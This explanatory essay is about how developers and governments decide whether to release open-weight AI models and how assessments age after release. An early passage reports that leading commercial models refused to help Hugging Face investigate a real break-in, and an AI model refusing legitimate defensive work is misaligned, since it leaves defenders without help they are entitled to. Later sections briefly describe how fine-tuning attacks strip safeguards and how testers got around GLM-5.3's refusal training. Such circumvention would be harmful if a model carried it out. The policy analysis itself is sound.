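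A company that withholds a model's weights may also never use its option to release them later. Commey notes that controlled access protects subscription income whether or not it makes anyone safer, so a company may withhold a model for longer than is good for society. Conversely, a company may publish weights to weaken a competitor, while other people bear the harm from misuse.

Hosted models can also refuse to help people who need them for defence. According to Commey, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in only after leading commercial models had refused the work. The company wanted to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, which included real attack commands. Running GLM-5.2 on its own machines also kept the sensitive material inside the company. This is one incident, and a hosted service could reduce the problem by approving known defenders in advance.

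In the two-period example, waiting is better by 4, so publishing now would be better if waiting caused lasting harms greater than that. But such harms are often easier to reverse than a release, since no court can recall every copy of a file. A court can break up a monopoly, or a new competitor can take its customers, though either may take many years.

The power a developer gains by withholding a model also depends on what others publish. If several similar open-weight models are already available, withholding another does little to concentrate power, but it also does little to prevent misuse. Both effects are largest for a model with abilities that no open-weight model has yet.

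## How developers and governments judge releases now

In most countries, the developer alone decides whether to publish a model's weights. Developers usually test what the model can do on release day and compare it with models already available. Hardly any say how long they expect the result to hold, although the release is permanent.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company assessed gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. OpenAI found that the ordinary model did not reach the company's "High" capability level in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement. It then fine-tuned the model as an attacker might, and an internal advisory group concluded that the model still fell short of that level in biology and hacking. OpenAI also decided that the release would not significantly advance the biological capabilities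 of open-weight models, because on most tests at least one existing open-weight model came close to the fine-tuned version.

The High level is fixed, but the comparison with existing models changes whenever someone publishes a better one. OpenAI did not set how long either conclusion had to hold, although it could not revoke access if either proved wrong.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call this approach "a moving target" and object that OpenAI applied its own rules without outside oversight. Outside experts did comment on the fine-tuning method, and OpenAI listed the recommendations it had not adopted, but the company made the decision itself. Özcan and colleagues also point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable tests. OpenAI's procedure was therefore better than usual practice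 at the time, even though it did not account for methods beyond those OpenAI had in 2025.

### Meta's framework

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, revised in April 2026, covers chemical and biological weapons, hacking, and the loss of human control over AI. Meta describes specific catastrophes and rates each advanced model by how much it could contribute to them without safeguards. Meta classifies a model as high-risk if that contribution could be substantial, and may deploy it only with safeguards that bring the risk back down.

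Meta counts a catastrophe only if people could not cause it with existing tools other than general-purpose AI. This baseline hardly changes when better models come out, unlike a comparison with existing models. Meta also tests comparable models, but mainly to put its own results in context.

If Meta might publish a model, it trains the model further in the dangerous subject being tested to find the upper limit of its abilities. Hacking tests start with simple exercises, such as breaking into a single vulnerable machine. If the model solves at least 75% of the exercises in any category within ten attempts, Meta treats it as high-risk until Meta has finished harder tests. Breaking into one realistic company network without setting off an alarm can be enough to confirm the rating.

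These tests measure what a model can do at release. Meta tests the model with the kinds of tools and scaffolding that people already have, and adds no explicit margin for better ones. It reviews the framework at least once a year and may then retest older models, but does not promise to.

In April, Meta changed its rule for a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". For open weights, it commits to testing those mitigations against people who can train the model further. At least one such attack succeeded against every model in TamperBench, so if Meta applies its standard strictly, it may be unable to publish a high-risk model at all. But its example of an acceptable result in biology is much more lenient, requiring the model to refuse or answer safely 80% of the time, and 40% of the time under typical attacks. Meta may demand more where the form of release increases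 the risk. It would need to do so for open weights, because an attacker can keep trying in private until the model complies.

The framework can apply twice to a single model, such as Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. In August 2026, five days after launching it as a hosted model, Meta promised to publish its weights (Patience, 2026, *Meta Reopens Its Models*). *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) announced the weights on October 15. The framework requires an updated risk report when a hosted model becomes open-weight. Meta is keeping a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). The company has also announced an independent board to govern model releases, which will matter most if it has the power to block them.

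### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind and Anthropic keep their strongest models hosted, so their policies mainly determine what safeguards a model needs and who may use it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes such policies as if-then commitments, in which a company adds safeguards it has specified in advance if a model crosses a capability threshold.

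Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both tried to account for improvements in elicitation by repeating their tests. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, set a goal of testing again after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 called for a new full assessment after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. Both companies have since rewritten these policies. Repeated testing works well for hosted models because a company that gets a worrying result can restrict the model the same day. A new test of Google's open-weight Gemma models could only provide a warning, because Google cannot restrict copies that people have already downloaded.

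Tests may also fail to give a clear answer. Zhang reports that in February 2026, after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately well-funded state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could still offer the model with safeguards and monitor its use, but a developer with the same doubt about open weights would have to either release them without those controls or withhold them.

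Zhang proposes that, before testing, developers describe the attacker they have in mind, including the attacker's skills, money and time horizon. "Safe against a small team for one month" is a much weaker claim than "safe against a small team for three years", but readers cannot tell which one a test report supports if the report leaves out the time horizon.

### What Chinese developers publish

DeepSeek and Moonshot have published detailed technical reports on their models but much less about worst-case misuse. DeepSeek released the weights of R1 in January 2025, and a peer-reviewed article about the model appeared in *Nature* that September. Tse and colleagues count peer review as good practice, but here it came too late to affect the release. Moonshot's 2025 report on Kimi K2 included attempts to trick the model into giving harmful answers. These tests measure how well a model refuses,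 which matters little once someone fine-tunes it. Casper and colleagues knew of no test of hostile fine-tuning that either company had published.

In August 2026, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 to strengthen its safeguards because the model had become better at finding vulnerabilities than the company had planned, Cornelißen reports. Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to search code for flaws, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed open weights for safety reasons.

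Z.ai trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Only the refusal training is built into the published weights, and Anthropic's testers easily got around it.

Z.ai's model card lists GLM-5.3's coding and hacking scores beside those of rival models. It includes no results from the two weeks of safety tests and no threshold at which Z.ai would have withheld the weights, so outsiders cannot tell whether any result could have stopped the release. According to the Chinese technology site IT Home, the licence requires a security review only from companies with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model as a service; this requirement does nothing to stop criminals from using the model.

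### The November 2026 framework

Concordia AI and Z.ai published their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* three months after that release. In it, Tse and colleagues recommend judging a hosted model as its developer will run it, with refusals and monitoring in place. They would judge an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced user could extract from it through fine-tuning. Such a user has expertise, private data, money and computing comparable to the developer's own. Open weights therefore need a lower threshold, but Tse and colleagues do not quantify the difference.

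Their procedure sorts models into three zones. A green model is acceptable even if someone strips its safeguards or fine-tunes it for harm, so the developer may publish the weights. The developer should restrict a yellow model or release it gradually, for example to approved researchers or through the developer's servers. The developer suspends the release of a red model. Yellow is the hardest case because most of the measures that make a yellow model tolerable stop working once the weights are public.

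The baseline for judging a release includes existing tools and hosted models. Models that surpass the best hosted ones get the most intensive tests and an outside audit, those at the same level get standard tests, and those well below it get lighter ones. Scaling the tests this way saves effort, but the comparison can understate the risk because hosted models are only partial substitutes for open-weight ones.

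The framework has no fixed time horizon. Under it, developers should repeat tests after they materially change a model's training, tools or form of release. These triggers don't include outsiders finding a better way to use an unchanged model. Tse and colleagues also ask developers to review periodically whether growing capabilities have changed the right threshold, but this affects only later releases.

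Under the framework, if a published model later turns out to be red, the response has to come from the rest of the world, such as hosting sites and companies that run the model for others. The framework leaves open who is responsible when someone modifies a published model for harm. It is voluntary, and one of its two publishers sells the kind of model it covers. Even so, it calls for considerably more than Z.ai showed the public before releasing GLM-5.3.

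### European law

The EU AI Act excuses developers of open-source models from some documentation duties. This exemption does not extend to frontier models, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft, whether or not the weights are public.

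A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 describes how to comply with the EU AI Act. Companies that sign it decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and leave a safety margin, partly to allow for improvements in capability after the assessment. Of current procedures, this comes closest to accounting for a model's eventual capability, but each company chooses the size of its own margin. The French developer Mistral committed to the Code (Özcan et al., 2025), while Meta refused to sign it.

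Someone who modifies a published model can take on the developer's duties if the change is large enough. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the compute used to train the original model. Most fine-tuning uses less than 1%, so a person could remove a model's safeguards and stay far below the threshold.

If an assessment proves wrong, the Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This is a strong power over a hosted model, but once weights are published, an order can do little more than remove them from official pages and stop European companies from selling access.

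### American and Chinese policy

In a 2024 report, NTIA advised the US government not to restrict open weights for now, but to collect evidence about their risks and prepare to act on it. Zhang notes that there is still no clear mechanism for moving from monitoring to restriction. President Trump rescinded the executive order behind the report in January 2025, and that July his administration's AI Action Plan encouraged open-weight models. The government's testing centre, CAISI, still evaluates important models, but its assessment of GLM-5.3 came about three weeks after the weights were released. California's law on frontier AI requires developers to publish how they manage risks but does not prescribe a particular test.

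The US government has acted more forcefully on hosted models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched off both models for all customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

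No order could switch off GLM-5.3 in the same way. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they are applied at the right points in the supply chain. Controls on advanced chips, for example, make it harder to train the next model or run a large one for many users, but they don't stop people from running copies on hardware they already own.

In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, they called this use a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives. This could reduce American dependence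 on Chinese developers, but criminals could still use the same weights, and more American releases could give them more models to choose from.

China's 2023 rules for generative AI apply to both open and hosted models, but Özcan and colleagues found that they mainly cover content, intellectual property and users' rights. More recent guidance comes from TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity. Under it, as Tse and colleagues summarise it, developers and open-source communities should agree on common rules, tell users about the risks of a downloaded model and name prohibited uses. Warnings and prohibitions may help a careful company, but they don't require the developer to find out what a hostile user could do.

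### What can still change after publication

Several remedies take delayed harm seriously, but some stop working as soon as the weights are public.

| Remedy | What it can still change after publication |
|---|---|
| Safety margin | Nothing for that model, though a wrong forecast can lead to a larger margin for the next |
| Staged release | Nothing, once the last stage makes the weights public |
| Early access for defenders | Repairs keep protecting everyone who has installed them |
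| Repeated testing | Warnings, defensive priorities and later release decisions |
| Funding for defences | The damage that any model can do, old or new |

GLM-5.3 shows how hard it is to choose a safety margin. According to its model card, it has the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights had been public since June, and all its gains came from further training. In about two months, the score for finding known flaws rose only from 77.2 for GLM-5.2 to 84.5 for GLM-5.3. On a harder test of 869 exploitation tasks, GLM-5.3 solved 105 within two hours, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2. A margin based on the gain in finding flaws would have been much too small to cover the gain in exploiting them. Z.ai used its own staff and training methods, so the result does not show that criminals could have done the same with GLM-5.2, but a well-resourced user might achieve this kind of improvement. Z.ai wrote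 that the model's hacking ability had developed faster than it expected.

Staged release helps only if the developer is willing to stop before full release. Z.ai's delay lasted two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts it with OpenAI and Anthropic's lasting requirement that organisations register before using the companies' strongest hacking models. Registration lets a company keep its decision open for as long as it wants, whereas a developer planning to release open weights must eventually give up that control or abandon the release.

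Giving defenders early access has more lasting effects, because the flaws they fix stay fixed. Under its framework, Meta would consider doing this when a model is strong enough at hacking. Recipients could include software companies and important open-source projects. The benefit depends on how much they can fix in the time available.

Repeated testing of old weights is the most neglected of these remedies. AISI and CAISI mostly test new models, since those are usually the most dangerous. A public body could also retest the same set of older models each year, using the best new training methods and scaffolding, and publish how far the scores had risen while keeping dangerous details private. It could not withdraw the models, but it could warn defenders about a new ability before attackers used it widely. It would also give developers a series of measurements, which nobody has now, on which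 to base their safety margins.

Funding defences such as DNA synthesis screening helps whether or not the forecast was right, although building them can take years. Özcan and colleagues suggest that AI safety institutes share what they learn with organisations that already track new threats, such as the scientific advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

### If others publish anyway

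A common objection to restraint is that it achieves little when others release similar models. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Meta chief Mark Zuckerberg applies similar reasoning to countries. According to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026), he does not think restricting foreign open models would be effective, and he wants the US government to support American ones. Meta benefits from that policy, but the objection does not depend on who makes it, because a law that binds only American developers cannot stop a release in China.

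The usual reply is that withholding a model can still gain time, though how much depends on who withholds it. A developer whose model is no better than those already public gains almost none, while the leading developer can gain months, as Anthropic did by restricting Mythos Preview.

If Z.ai had kept the weights of GLM-5.3 private, attackers who wanted an open-weight model as good at hacking would probably have had to wait until November for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Withholding the weights would have delayed these attackers by at most about three months, assuming Moonshot would have released its model at the same time anyway. During those months, defenders could still have used GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's servers, but Z.ai would have lost some of the publicity and customers that open weights bring.
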